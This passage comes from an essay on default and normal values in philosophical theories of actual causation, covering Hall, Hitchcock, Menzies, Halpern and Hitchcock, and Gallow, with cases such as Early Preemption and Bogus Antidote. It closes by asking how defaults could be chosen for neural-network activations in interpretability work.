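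We can easily include enough variables in a neuron diagram by including every neuron. But in real situations, we have to know where something new might happen before we can tell whether the model would miss it. This fits the modest view of causal models that Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, attributes to Hall. On that view, the models are tools for representing a causal or counterfactual situation we already understand, and we should not expect a complete theory of causation from them.

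### Threats that never appear and threats that cancel themselves

The second matching diagram is an example of what Hall calls a non-existent threat. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald illustrates this with a neighbourhood patrol. The patrol causes a family to sleep peacefully if it stops a burglary, but it is only a safeguard if nobody attempts one. A theory that lets us suppose there was a burglar when we test for dependence will treat the patrol as a cause in both cases. Hall's account doesn't permit that supposition in the second case, because a burglar's presence is neither the actual state nor the default.

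The role of context is clearer in an example where a fielder catches a ball heading towards a window. In one version, a second fielder behind her would have caught it. In the other, a brick wall behind her would have stopped it. The window would have survived without her catch in both versions, but it seems much more natural to credit her with saving it when the backup is another fielder.

Let F be 1 if the first fielder makes the catch, and K be 1 if the backup is in place. Once the ball is in the air, the window breaks only if F and K are both 0. The equations are the same whether the backup is a second fielder or a wall, but K has a different default in each case. A person has to do something to be ready to intercept a ball, so the second fielder's default is K = 0. Setting K to 0 gives a reduction in which the window's survival depends on the first catch. A wall stays where it is if nothing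 acts on it, so its default is K = 1, and no reduction sets K to 0.

This example extends Hall's definition slightly by allowing the effect to be a default outcome, in this case that the window stays intact. It also shows that judgments about defaults and credit can depend on context. If somebody had built the wall that morning to protect the window, it would be less obvious that the wall's presence is a default, and perhaps also less obvious that the fielder deserves no credit.

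In another kind of case, which Hall calls a *short circuit*, a single event creates a threat and also cancels it. Suppose neuron A makes E fire unless D inhibits E. Neuron C stimulates both T and G. T would make D fire, but G inhibits D:

- A = 1, C = 1
- T = C
- G = C
- D = T and not-G
- E = A and not-D

D never fires, whether or not C does, so C makes no difference to E. But many theories of token causation test for dependence along one path while holding everything off that path fixed. If we hold T at its actual value of 1 and set C to 0, then G is 0, D fires and E does not. Such a theory counts C as a cause of E because C protects E from a threat that C itself produced.

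Hall's account avoids the verdict that C causes E. A reduction in which C and E both fire must have A = 1 and C = 1, which are the actual starting values. E doesn't depend on C in the actual situation, so C is not a cause. Hall gets this result because he generates variants only by changing exogenous variables. If we could also hold T at 1 by intervention, every variable would still have its actual value, but E would depend on C, and C would count as a cause.

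McDonald discusses a short circuit involving people, known as Bogus Antidote. Bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into King's coffee. Assassin is obliged to poison the coffee but doesn't want to kill King. She sees the spill, realises that the poison will now be harmless, and adds it. King survives. It seems odd to say that the antidote caused his survival, since Assassin wouldn't have added the poison without it.

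Let X be 1 if Bodyguard spills the antidote, Y be 1 if Assassin does *not* add poison, and Z be 1 if King survives. Then X = 1, Y = not-X and Z = X or Y, which has the same form as Hitchcock's three-variable model of Early Preemption. With only these variables, X is not a cause in either case on Hall's account, which is right for the antidote but wrong for the poisoner. The account gives different verdicts only when the model of Early Preemption also includes Backup's readiness, so the difference depends on the choice of variables as well as on defaults.

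### Could better models replace defaults?

Some philosophers think that choosing the right variables makes defaults unnecessary. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue in *Cause without Default* (2017) that the troublesome models leave out essential structure. McDonald agrees, but objects that they don't say which structure is essential. She proposes that a suitable model must include every event whose variable would partially mediate between two others. N partially mediates between X and Z if N depends on X, and Z depends on both N and X. In Bogus Prevention, where Bodyguard adds antidote to coffee that nobody has poisoned, the missing variable represents whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Once the model includes it, the antidote affects survival only through neutralisation. Survival depends on the antidote only if we suppose that there was poison, but then neutralisation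 would occur, which it actually did not. McDonald adopts a theory of causation that forbids changing the actual values along the path being tested, so the antidote is not a cause, and she gets this result without defaults. She also has independent reasons for avoiding defaults. Many kinds of norms can affect what people regard as normal, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. And if social conventions help to determine what causes what, causation is no longer mind-independent.

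Hall has a reasonable answer to the worry about norms, since whether a neuron stays dormant when nothing stimulates it has little to do with convention or morality. The examples of the rock and the wall show that context still matters, but this is a weaker dependence on us than if causation depended on an office's rules.

The matching neuron diagrams are a harder test for McDonald's rule because they have no missing neuron. She could get the right verdict by adding a variable N for C's signal blocking B's, with N = B and C, and D = B and not-N. But in a neuron diagram, "C blocks B's signal" seems to mean only that B and C both fire and D therefore doesn't, and McDonald requires different variables to represent events that are logically and conceptually distinct. She could reply that blocking is a real process inside D, but then she would be rejecting the stipulation that the diagram is complete.

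Short circuits also support Hall's account. Even with a variable for neutralisation added to Bogus Antidote, the theory McDonald uses still implies that Bodyguard's spill is a cause of King's survival. McDonald suggests that this may be correct, and that perhaps we resist it only because calling the spill a cause sounds like praise, which Bodyguard doesn't deserve for removing a threat she created. But McDonald concedes that accounts with defaults have an advantage for anyone who is sure that the spill was not a cause. She thinks this may be the only reason to prefer Gallow's theory to her own.

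### Where the account comes under pressure

Hitchcock (2009) replies to Hall in a paper with the same main title, *Structural Equations and Causation*, which defends the structural equations approach and presents six counterexamples to Hall's theory. A small change to Early Preemption shows one way the theory can run into difficulty. Suppose a single phone call gets Assassin his poison and puts Backup on alert. Assassin poisons the coffee and Victim dies. Neither Assassin nor Backup could have acted without the call, but once it was made, Victim would have died whichever of them acted.

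Assassin still seems to be the killer, but no reduction shows this if the call and Assassin's act are the only exogenous variables. Cancelling the call disarms Backup but also takes away Assassin's poison, so the death no longer occurs. If we leave the call in place, Backup is ready and the death does not depend on Assassin.

The equations for the poisoning have the same form as those for a railway switch that sends a train down one of two tracks to the same station. The train's arrival depends on its departure but not on the switch, and many people would deny that setting the switch caused the arrival. Hall could separate the cases by adding an exogenous variable to each: Backup's willingness to kill in the poisoning, and the condition of the unused track in the railway case. Willingness to kill is plausibly a deviation, so a reduction can remove it, and the death then depends on Assassin.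 An intact track is already in its default state, so adding a variable for it changes nothing. This seems a good answer, though it again relies on finding the right extra variable.

Variables with many values create a different problem. In a diagram with only two values per neuron, a change either restores a default or brings in something new. With continuous values, a change can simply make something a little weaker. Suppose that neurons fire at different strengths, with 0 as the default, and take this version of early preemption:

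- A = 2, C = 3
- D = C + 0.1 × A
- B = A if C is 0, and otherwise B = 0
- E = 1 if B + D is at least 2, and otherwise E = 0

In the actual situation, D = 3.2, B = 0 and E = 1. Setting C to 0 leaves E at 1, because B rises to 2. As before, we would like to show that C is a cause by setting A to 0, which would make E depend on C. But D would then be 3, which is neither its actual value of 3.2 nor its default of 0, so the variant is not a reduction. Taken literally, Hall's definition implies that C is not a cause, even though the only obstacle is a drop of 0.2 in D.

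An obvious fix would be to allow any value between the actual value and the default. This would allow D = 3, so C would again count as a cause. But to apply the fix to activations that are vectors, we would first have to define "between".

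## What do Menzies and theories of normality add?

Hitchcock and Hall assign defaults to variables one at a time. Peter Menzies started instead from the normal behaviour of a whole system and asked what made a difference to it. Other theories rank entire situations by how normal they are. Both approaches could be useful when individual variables have no obvious resting state.

### Making a difference to the normal course

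In *Difference-Making in Context* (2004), Menzies argued that if causation is just counterfactual dependence, too many things count as causes. Suppose a man gets lung cancer after years of smoking. He would not have got it if he had never smoked, but the same is true if he had never had lungs or had never been born, and it seems absurd to say that his birth caused his cancer. David Lewis would have counted all three as causes and said that we single out smoking because of what interests us. Menzies thought a theory of causation should itself distinguish smoking from the other two.

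On his view, we judge causal claims relative to a model of the situation, which treats it as a system of a certain kind, governed by certain laws. Together these determine a normal course of events. The system starts in an initial state that is normal for its kind and develops according to the laws, without interference. The worlds in which this happens are the normal worlds. C then makes a difference to E, relative to the model, if and only if:

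- if C were the case, E would be the case, and
- if C were not the case, E would not be the case.

In Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, the first condition holds whenever C and E both occurred, because the actual world is the closest world to itself. Menzies measures closeness from the normal worlds instead, so the condition can fail even when both occurred.

Suppose the system is a man, who normally has lungs and doesn't smoke. He doesn't get lung cancer in the normal worlds, but he does in the nearest worlds where he smokes for years, so smoking meets both conditions. Having lungs fails the first condition, because the nearest worlds where he has lungs are the normal worlds, where he doesn't get lung cancer. His birth fails it for the same reason.

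Which factor counts as the cause can depend on the model. Menzies discusses an example from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which a farmer blames a famine on drought, while an international food agency blames the government for failing to build up reserves. The farmer regards a season with rain as normal. The agency might regard occasional drought as normal and expect a government to prepare for it, so from its point of view the missing reserves made the difference.

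Menzies continued to defend the context-dependence of causal claims in *Causation in Context* (2007). In *Causal Models, Token Causation, and Processes* (2004), he examined counterexamples to Pearl's theory of token causation and proposed changes to the theory. One could express his idea of a normal course in structural equations by giving every exogenous variable its default value and solving for the rest, so only the exogenous variables would need defaults of their own. For a neural network, one would choose a normal input, and the trained weights would then determine a normal value for every activation.

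### Ranking situations by normality

Menzies's normal worlds affect which counterfactuals are true. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008), the equations alone determine which counterfactuals are true, and normality only determines which counterfactual situations can support a causal claim.

In this theory, a *world* assigns a value to every variable in the model. Each world has a rank, with 0 for reasonably normal worlds and higher numbers for less normal ones. Halpern starts from his earlier definition with Pearl, which requires B to depend on A under some suitable contingency. To show this dependence, we need a world, called a *witness*, in which both A and B are absent. Halpern also requires the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world.

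He applies this to a hospital with 100 doctors. Billy is ill on Monday, and doctor 1 is assigned to him but forgets to give him his medicine. Billy is still ill on Tuesday. He would have recovered if any of the 100 doctors had treated him, but only doctor 1's failure seems to be a cause. Halpern ranks the worlds like this:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned and none treats Billy | 0 |
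| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him | 2 |
| One doctor is assigned and a different one treats him | 3 |

The actual world has rank 2. The witness for doctor 1 has rank 1, so doctor 1's omission is a cause. The witness for any other doctor has rank 3, which is too abnormal for that doctor's omission to count as a cause.

Halpern objects that Hall and Hitchcock assume each variable has a normal setting, whereas it is normal for a doctor to treat Billy only if that doctor is assigned to him. Hitchcock could partly answer this objection, because his inertial variables already allow one variable's default to depend on another's value. He could similarly say that a doctor's default is to treat Billy if assigned to him, and not to treat him otherwise.

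Halpern considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than the actual world, but decided this was too demanding. If a candidate wins an election 6 votes to 5 and all voting patterns are equally normal, no witness would be strictly more normal, so no vote would be a cause of the victory.

Allowing ties creates a problem in Bogus Prevention, where Bodyguard adds antidote to coffee that nobody has poisoned. Halpern's sample ranking gives rank 0 to coffee with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to coffee with one of them, and rank 2 to coffee with both. The actual world, with only antidote, and the witness, with only poison, therefore both have rank 1, so the antidote counts as a cause of Victim's survival. Halpern says that the witness is less normal, but that requires a different ranking, in which poison alone is less normal than antidote alone.

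Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, find such a ranking unnatural. They replace the numbers with a partial ordering, in which some worlds cannot be compared. Roughly, one world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and none has a less typical value. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, they are usually incomparable. In Bogus Prevention, the witness has a less typical value for poison and a more typical one for antidote. It is therefore not at least as normal as the actual world, so the antidote is not a cause. In Early Preemption, the witness is a world where neither Assassin nor Backup poisons the coffee. That world is more normal than the actual world, so Assassin's act is a cause.

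Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ordering to rank causes from better to worse. They compare the most normal witness for each candidate, and expect people to be more willing to call a candidate a cause if its most normal witness is more normal than those of its rivals.

An experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser illustrates this. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk for administrative assistants. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take hers anyway. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that Smith caused the problem, and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant. A pen would have been left if either had refrained, but the world in which the professor refrains is more normal,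 because the professor broke the rule.

When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7, the gap was smaller, with average ratings of 4.05 for Smith and 2.51 for the assistant. In another version, where Smith was also allowed to take pens, the averages were 3.0 for Smith and 3.53 for the assistant. The assistant's rating rose although the assistant's behaviour had not changed, which supports the idea that people compare candidates. But Smith's 4.05 is barely above the midpoint, so it is weaker evidence that people regarded Smith as a cause.

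Grading can also explain why causes further back in a chain seem weaker. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a match ignites rum on a ship, the ship burns, its insurer loses a fortune, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. The suicide depends on the match only if there is rum nearby, other flammable material, an insurance policy and an unstable executive, all of which they treat as atypical. It depends on the financial loss as long as the executive is unstable. The loss therefore has a more normal witness and is the better cause.

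### Choosing what counts as normal

In their earlier paper on modelling, Halpern and Hitchcock list several kinds of norm that influence people's causal judgments:

- *Statistical norms* concern what happens most often. If Mr. Jones usually leaves work at 5:30, leaving early is abnormal.
- *Moral norms* concern right and wrong. People with different views about abortion can disagree about whether poor care for a fetus caused a miscarriage.
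- *Institutional norms* include laws and office policies, such as the rule about pens.
- *Norms of proper functioning* concern how things like hearts and spark plugs are supposed to work.

These norms can conflict. The professors regularly took pens, so Smith's behaviour was statistically normal even though it broke the policy. The formal theory doesn't settle which norm should matter more. It can also represent defaults that have little to do with social norms, such as a system's starting state or the way it develops when undisturbed.

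Halpern and Hitchcock worry that this gives the modeller too much freedom. Someone who wants to deny that A caused B can rank the actual world as more normal than every witness. But the normality requirement can only remove causes from those that the original definition allows, so no ranking can create a cause if the equations provide no witness.

They respond that modellers can defend or criticise a ranking with reasons, as lawyers do. When a seat belt breaks in a crash and the passenger dies, we might call the belt a cause of the death if it was weaker than the law requires. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, we would blame the circumstances of the crash. They don't expect such reasons to identify one correct ranking in every case.

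Their treatment of a short circuit shows why the worry remains. Two bodyguards want to appear to have foiled a poisoning. The first adds an antidote to Victim's drink, and the second adds poison only after seeing the antidote go in. Let A be 1 if the antidote goes in, P be 1 if the poison does, and S be 1 if Victim survives. The equations are P = A and S = A or not-P. If 0 is typical for both A and P, the witness with A = 0 and P = 1 is more normal than the actual world, where both are 1. The antidote would then count as a cause of Victim's survival, which most people deny.

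Halpern and Hitchcock say that we should also consider how typical it is for P to depend on A in a given way. The most typical pattern is that the second bodyguard never adds poison. Adding it only after the antidote is less typical, and adding it regardless is the least typical. The witness contains poison without antidote, so it involves the least typical pattern. This makes it incomparable with the actual world, so the antidote does not count as a cause. It is sensible to distinguish a deceitful bodyguard from a murderous one, but the simpler ranking also seemed sensible before it gave the wrong answer.

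Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their theory makes token causation partly subjective, because they think objectivity belongs to the equations.

### Defaults as part of the model

Gallow also adds defaults to the equations, but uses them to trace causal processes one variable at a time. His causal models include a specification of which values are default, as well as variables and equations, and interventions leave that specification unchanged. He notes that such a theory is incomplete without an independent account of which values are default. He doesn't supply one in that paper, and assumes only that a neuron's default is to stay dormant.

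In his later theory, Gallow starts with a cause and traces its consequences through the model. Each step is a contrast, such as "Assassin poisoned the coffee rather than not". A step is *deviant* if the alternative value is more default than the actual one, and otherwise it is a default step. The rules are roughly as follows:

1. Consider the variables in order, starting with those closest to the cause.
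2. For each variable, switch all its parents that are already in the process to their alternative values, and leave its other parents as they actually were. The variable can join the process only if its value changes.
3. If a deviant step can join, it must.
4. A default step may be left out. But once one has joined, every later step that can join must do so, until the branches come back together in a single variable.

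If the process includes the effect, the starting event is a cause of that effect, provided the process has no unnecessary starting events. A process that includes only deviant steps is a *productive process*, and one that includes every possible step is a *dependence process*. A dependence process links two events exactly when the second depends counterfactually on the first.

In the three-variable model of Early Preemption, Assassin acts (A = 1), Backup acts only if Assassin doesn't (B = not-A), and the victim dies if either acts (D = A or B). Backup's inaction is a possible step, but we can leave it out because it is a default one. If we then switch A to 0 and leave B at its actual value of 0, D changes from 1 to 0, so Assassin's act is a cause of the death. To reach the same verdict, Hall's account needed an extra variable for Backup's readiness.

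The rule that deviant steps must be included matters in a case called Tornado. Aunt Em sees a tornado coming and shelters in the cellar. The tornado destroys her house, but she survives. Let T be 1 if there is a tornado, C be 1 if she is in the cellar, W be 1 if the house is wrecked, and S be 1 if she survives. The equations are C = T, W = T, and S = C or not-W. The wrecked house is deviant, so we must include it. Switching both C and W to 0 leaves S at 1, because Aunt Em would be safe in an intact house. The tornado is therefore not a cause of her survival.

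Gallow applies the fourth rule to the lamp with a left and a right wire. Neither switch position is more default than the other, so having the switch on the left rather than the right is a default step, and we must trace the changes in both wires. Switching the left wire off and the right one on leaves the lamp lit, so the position of the switch is not a cause of the light.

Gallow earlier wanted a theory whose verdicts stay the same when a modeller removes an inessential variable from the middle of a path. He gave up this requirement because of a pair of cases involving Muppets. In one, Fozzie and Harry each have a switch, and $1,000,000 burns if the switches end up misaligned. The switches start out misaligned, so Fozzie flips his to save the money. Harry responds by flipping his, and the money burns. Fozzie's flip doesn't seem to be a cause of the money burning.

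In the other case, Kermit flips a switch that activates a bomb, which burns the money. Miss Piggy would have activated her own bomb if he hadn't. Kermit does seem to be a cause. But if we remove the variable for Miss Piggy's bomb, the equations and defaults are the same as in Fozzie's case. The extra variable matters because it takes a default value, which we can leave out when tracing the process. Gallow's later theory guarantees only that adding a variable along a path never removes a cause, though it may reveal a new one. He had earlier objected that Hitchcock's verdicts change when a modeller leaves out a variable. That objection is now weaker, because some of Gallow's own verdicts change too.

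### Can a default value be a cause?

It would be easy to summarise all these theories with the slogan that only deviations count as causes. Two cases can test it. In Omission, Bodyguard withholds the antidote and Victim dies of the poison. In the other case, which we can call Restraint, Assassin doesn't poison the coffee, there is no antidote, and Victim lives. Withholding the antidote and not poisoning the coffee are both defaults. The difference is that the outcome is deviant in Omission but default in Restraint. Applying each theory's definition gives these verdicts:

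| Theory | Does withholding the antidote cause the death? | Does not poisoning cause the survival? |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Hitchcock | Not if inaction is more normal than action | Not if inaction is more normal than action |
| Menzies | Not if the normal course has no poison and no antidote | Yes, on the two conditions alone |
| Hitchcock | No verdict | Yes |
| Hall | Yes, if the definition covers omissions | Yes, if the definition covers omissions |
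| Gallow | Yes | Yes |

The slogan fits Halpern and Hitchcock's theory best. If a variable has its typical value, changing only that variable to an atypical one generally gives a world less normal than the actual one, and such a world can't be a witness. A referee suggested a case where this seems wrong, in which a dam holds during exceptionally heavy rain and saves a town. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that what is typical for the dam can depend on the rain. Breaking would not be atypical in such a storm, so the dam's holding can be a cause. They can also allow omissions to be causes in general, by ranking action as no less normal than inaction.

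For Menzies and Hitchcock, the slogan is true only of deviant outcomes. If Bodyguard's inaction is part of the normal course, the nearest worlds with that inaction are normal worlds, where Victim lives, so Menzies's first condition fails. Both of his conditions hold in Restraint, but his informal idea that a cause makes a difference *to* the normal course suggests he might not count this as causation. In Hitchcock's theory, if the first variable in a self-contained network has its default value, every later variable does too, so a default value can never cause a deviant one within that network. The death in Omission depends only parasitically on the missing antidote, so his theory does not settle whether the missing antidote caused it. But Restraint has a self-contained network in which Victim's survival depends on what Assassin did, so the default value is a cause.

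Hall defines causation only for events that occurred, which in a neuron diagram are firings. The slogan is true of his definition only because of that restriction. If we extend the definition to omissions, an omission is a cause whenever the effect counterfactually depends on it. Halpern and Hitchcock report that Hall argued elsewhere that omissions have a secondary causal status.

The slogan is false of Gallow's theory, where any value an effect depends on is at least part of a cause, whether that value is default or deviant. Default values matter in his theory mainly because we can leave them out when tracing a process.

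## What happens to causal claims in a system with no default state?

The theories described so far all assume that some state of a variable, or of a whole situation, counts as normal or at rest. Hall also describes an imaginary system with no such state, a *cellular automaton*, which is a grid of cells that change colour together in steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its own current colour and its neighbours'. There are four colours, and the rule doesn't single out any of them as the colour of a cell where nothing is happening.

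In a neuron diagram, the question "What if this neuron had not fired?" has one answer, because the neuron would have been dormant. But the question "What if this cell had not been red?" doesn't specify which other colour to imagine. Hall responds that we have to ask the second question for each of the other colours.

### One question with three answers

A simple rule for a single row of cells shows why this matters. Put the colours in a cycle that runs from red to yellow, green, blue and back to red:

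- If a cell's two neighbours have the same colour, the cell takes the colour after theirs in the cycle.
- Otherwise, it takes the colour after its own.

Suppose a blue cell has a red neighbour on its left and a yellow one on its right. The neighbours differ, so the cell turns red. The table shows what would have happened if the left neighbour had been another colour.

| Left neighbour | Cell's next colour |
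|---|---|
| Red (actual) | Red |
| Yellow | Green |
| Green | Red |
| Blue | Red |

The outcome would have been different if the left neighbour had been yellow instead of red, but not if it had been green or blue. We would therefore say that the outcome depended on the neighbour if yellow were the default, but not if green were. The rule gives no reason to prefer either default, because it treats all four colours alike. If we changed every cell to the next colour in the cycle, the same rule would still describe the row.

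Hall's criterion for a default colour, given in a footnote, is that once every cell has it, every cell keeps it. No colour meets this criterion under the rule above, since an all-red row turns yellow, then green, then blue. In John Conway's Game of Life, an automaton whose cells are either live or dead, only the dead state meets it. An all-dead grid stays dead, but in an all-live grid every cell dies of overcrowding.

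The criterion doesn't always pick out a single state. If we change the rule so that a cell takes its neighbours' colour when they match and otherwise keeps its own, a row of any one colour stays as it is. All four colours then pass, and we still can't say which colour the red cell would have been. The criterion can't pick out just one colour under any rule that treats every colour alike, because either all of them pass or none do.

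### Threats and backups

Hall conjectures that talk of threats and preemption makes sense only where there are defaults. In the example, if the left neighbour had been yellow instead of red, the blue cell would have turned green instead of red. It is hard to say that the red neighbour protected the cell from turning green, because the cell changed colour anyway, and nothing in the rule makes turning green a disturbance and turning red the ordinary course of events. It is equally hard to identify a backup, because a backup stays idle unless it is needed, and no colour counts as being idle.

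Several of the theories support the conjecture when we apply them to a system without defaults:

- Hall's reductions allow each variable its actual value or its default. Without defaults, the only reduction is the actual situation, so C causes E only if E depends on C.
- Hitchcock's condition for a self-contained network applies when a variable's parents take default values. If there are no default values, nothing can violate the condition, so every network is self-contained and causation is again just dependence.
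- In Gallow's theory, if no value is more default than another, every step is a default step, and a process has to include everything that the change affects. This also leaves only dependence.

So without defaults, all three become the simple theory, which can't explain why Assassin killed Victim when Backup was waiting.

Halpern and Pearl's definition is a reason to doubt part of Hall's conjecture. It counts Assassin as a cause without using defaults, although it also wrongly counts the antidote that Bodyguard adds to harmless coffee. The conjecture therefore seems stronger for threats than for preemption. We can find some preempting causes using equations alone, but we need more than the equations to tell whether there was a threat at all.

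### Giving every alternative the same weight

Another approach considers all the alternatives together. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) develops a theory of actual causation for systems with discrete states, including artificial neural networks and cellular automata. One of its examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. Even a complete record of AlphaGo's parameters and internal states wouldn't directly show which part of the board caused a particular move.

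They object that philosophers keep adjusting their definitions to fit the latest counterexample, which usually has only two-valued variables. This makes it hard to know whether a definition will work for a system we have few intuitions about. Their own theory considers every counterfactual state of the system, whereas most earlier definitions look for a single suitable contingency.

To measure how an element's state x affects a later element's chance of being in state y, they keep x fixed and average over every possible state w of the other elements:

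π(y | x) = (1 / number of states w) × Σ P(y | do(x, w))

Here "do" means setting the elements by intervention. Every w has the same weight, so the result doesn't reflect how often the other elements are in each state.

In the row of coloured cells, we can average over the 16 combinations of colours for a cell and its right neighbour while keeping the left neighbour red. The cell turns red in 3 of them, yellow in 7, green in 3 and blue in 3. If we also average over the left neighbour's colour, each outcome has a chance of 4 in 16. The red left neighbour therefore made the cell slightly *less* likely to turn red, although in the actual situation the cell would have turned green if that neighbour had been yellow. These results differ because the average includes every combination of colours for the cell and its right neighbour, while the comparison with yellow keeps both at their actual colours.

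Equal weighting avoids having to choose a default, but it is harder to apply to a continuous activation because weight can't be spread evenly over all real numbers. If we limit an activation h to values between 0 and 4, the result still depends on the scale we use. Half the weight falls below h = 2 if we weight all values of h equally, but below h = 2.83 if we weight all values of h² equally. Albantakis and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their theory to discrete systems, where the modeller has already listed the possible states.

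### Is the mind like the automaton?

Hall suspects that the mind resembles the automaton. Beliefs make this plausible. Suppose someone is fairly confident that it will rain. If she weren't, she might be certain of rain, certain of sunshine, undecided, or thinking about something else. It isn't obvious which of these states her mind would return to if nothing acted on it. The suspicion is less convincing for pain, because being free of pain seems a natural default.

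Even if Hall is right about the mind, the brain's neurons could still have resting states. A biological neuron that receives no input settles near a characteristic voltage, but we can't infer from this what a person believes by default. Similarly, a computer running the automaton has memory cells that can be switched off, although none of the four colours means "off". We therefore have to look for defaults in the variables our causal claims are about. In most of the interpretability experiments described earlier, those variables are activations.

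### Five tests for an activation

The philosophers' accounts suggest five tests for whether some value is the default for an activation:

1. **Persistence.** Once the component has the value, it keeps it unless something changes it. This comes from Hitchcock's idea of a self-sustaining state.
2. **Isolation.** The component takes the value when nothing acts on it, which is how Hall identifies a default.
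3. **Inheritance.** When everything that feeds into the component is at its default, so is the component. This is Hitchcock's Principle of Sufficient Reason.
4. **Relabelling.** The same state is still the default if we use different numbers to represent the component's states. Hall's remarks about the labels 0 and 1 suggest this test.
5. **Normal course.** The component takes the value when a system of its kind starts out normally and runs without interference, as in Menzies's theory.

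None of these philosophers requires a default to pass all five. But a dormant neuron in an ordinary neuron diagram passes them all, if a normal starting state is one where nothing has stimulated the neurons. That makes it a useful standard of comparison.

The persistence test is difficult to apply to a single unit in a feedforward network. The network calculates the unit's value, uses it in the next layer, and calculates a new one for the next input, so the old value doesn't persist until something disturbs it. To apply the test, we would need two variables for the same quantity at different stages, such as Victim's being dead at 1:00 and at 2:00. A running total might provide them, but a value that the network uses once does not.

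The isolation test is clearer to apply, but we have to decide what it means for nothing to act on a unit. We could set all its inputs to zero or cut its incoming connections. Both leave only the unit's *bias*, a constant that the network learns during training and adds to the weighted sum of the inputs. But setting the inputs to zero leaves the unit alone only if zero means "no signal", which is part of what we are trying to find out. Cutting the connections resembles the empty environment that Hall rejected as a way of finding a person's default, because the network learned the bias while the unit was receiving inputs that are now missing.

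### What a bias does to zero

For the inheritance test, consider a layer with the equation:

y = ReLU(Wx + b)

In the equation y = ReLU(Wx + b), x is the vector of inputs, y is the vector of outputs, W is the matrix of weights, and b is the vector of biases. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose zero is the default for every input and output. If all the inputs are zero, Wx is zero too, so y = ReLU(b). For three units with biases of 0.5, 0 and −1, the outputs are 0.5, 0 and 0.

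The unit with the positive bias fails the test because its output is nonzero when all its inputs are zero. An all-zero input gives an all-zero output only if no bias is positive. A negative bias acts as a threshold, so the third unit outputs zero unless its weighted input exceeds 1.

We could pass the inheritance test by choosing other defaults. A unit with the equation y = ReLU(2x + 0.5) passes if the defaults are x = 0 and y = 0.5, but also if they are x = 3 and y = 6.5. We could even run a whole network on any input and call all the resulting activations defaults. This would pass because whenever a component's parents had their default values, the component would have its default value too. We can therefore use the test to rule out a particular set of defaults, but not to choose among the many sets that pass.

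Passing the inheritance test also doesn't guarantee that the separate networks connecting each input to the output are self-contained. For example, if y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the default for all three variables is zero, inputs of x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 give an output of 5. Setting x₁ to zero leaves an output of 3, and setting x₂ to zero leaves 2, neither of which is the default. On Hitchcock's account, the output therefore depends only parasitically on each input, even though the unit has no other inputs. Adding a bias of −4 reduces the original output to 1, and setting either input to zero then returns it to zero. Both networks are now self-contained, so both inputs are causes. Units that add up many inputs will often resemble the version without the bias, because removing one input leaves the others in place.

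### Is a bias a background condition or a missing cause?

Hitchcock takes a violation of his principle as a sign that the model has left something out, so a positive bias might be a missing cause. We could give the bias its own variable B with a default of zero, making the unit's equation y = ReLU(2x + B). The output is then zero when x and B are both zero, so the model satisfies the principle.

Alternatively, the bias could be a background condition, like digestion in the poisoning story. After training, a bias keeps the same value for every input unless someone changes it. If B is actually 0.5, the defaults for both B and y would then also be 0.5.

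These two treatments give different causal verdicts. Let x = 1 and B = 0.5, so that y = 2.5, and let the default for x be zero. Hitchcock's thesis gives these results:

| Treatment of the bias | Default for B | Default for y | Is the input a cause of y = 2.5? | Is the bias a cause of y = 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cause | 0 | 0 | No verdict, parasitic dependence | No verdict, parasitic dependence |
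| Background condition | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | No verdict, parasitic dependence |

If the bias is a missing cause, 0.5 is a deviant value for y. Setting x to zero still leaves y at 0.5, so the network connecting the input to the output is not self-contained. If the bias is a background condition, 0.5 is y's default, the input is a straightforward cause, and the bias has the same role as digestion.

Treating the bias as background seems better when the question is why a particular input produced a particular output, since the bias was the same for every other input. It is less suitable when the question is why two networks respond differently to the same input. If the networks differ only in this bias, the bias is the obvious cause. Whether the floor counts as background in Hall's example of the rock depends on the question in the same way.

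Under the background treatment, zero is not a universal off state. Each unit can have a different default, and these defaults depend on which inputs we treat as normal. For example, the default for y is 0.5 only if the default for x is zero.

### Changing the numbers without changing the function

Suppose a unit's activation h is 0, 0, 0 and 4 on four inputs, and the next unit computes 2h + 1, giving 1, 1, 1 and 9. If the network instead stores h′ = h + 3, the stored values are 3, 3, 3 and 7. If the next unit then computes 2h′ − 5, the results are still 1, 1, 1 and 9, so the function is unchanged.

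Setting the stored number to zero now has a different effect:

| | Storing h | Storing h′ = h + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values on the four inputs | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 7 |
| What the next unit reads | 2h + 1 | 2h′ − 5 |
| Result of setting the stored number to zero | 1 | −5 |
| Mean of the stored values | 1 | 4 |
| Result of setting the stored number to its mean | 3 | 3 |

In the original version, zero is the unit's most common value, and setting the stored number to zero gives the next unit a result that it gets on three of the four inputs. In the other version, the stored number is never zero, and setting it to zero gives the next unit −5, which it gets on none of the inputs. Setting the activation to zero is therefore a different intervention in each version. Replacing the activation with its mean has the same effect in both, because adding 3 to every value also adds 3 to the mean.

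h = 0 may still be the default, but not simply because we write it as zero. This is easier to see in Gallow's causal models, which specify default values separately from the equations. When we switch from h to h′, we also have to translate the defaults, so a default of 0 for h becomes a default of 3 for h′. Setting h′ to 3 has the same effect as setting h to 0.

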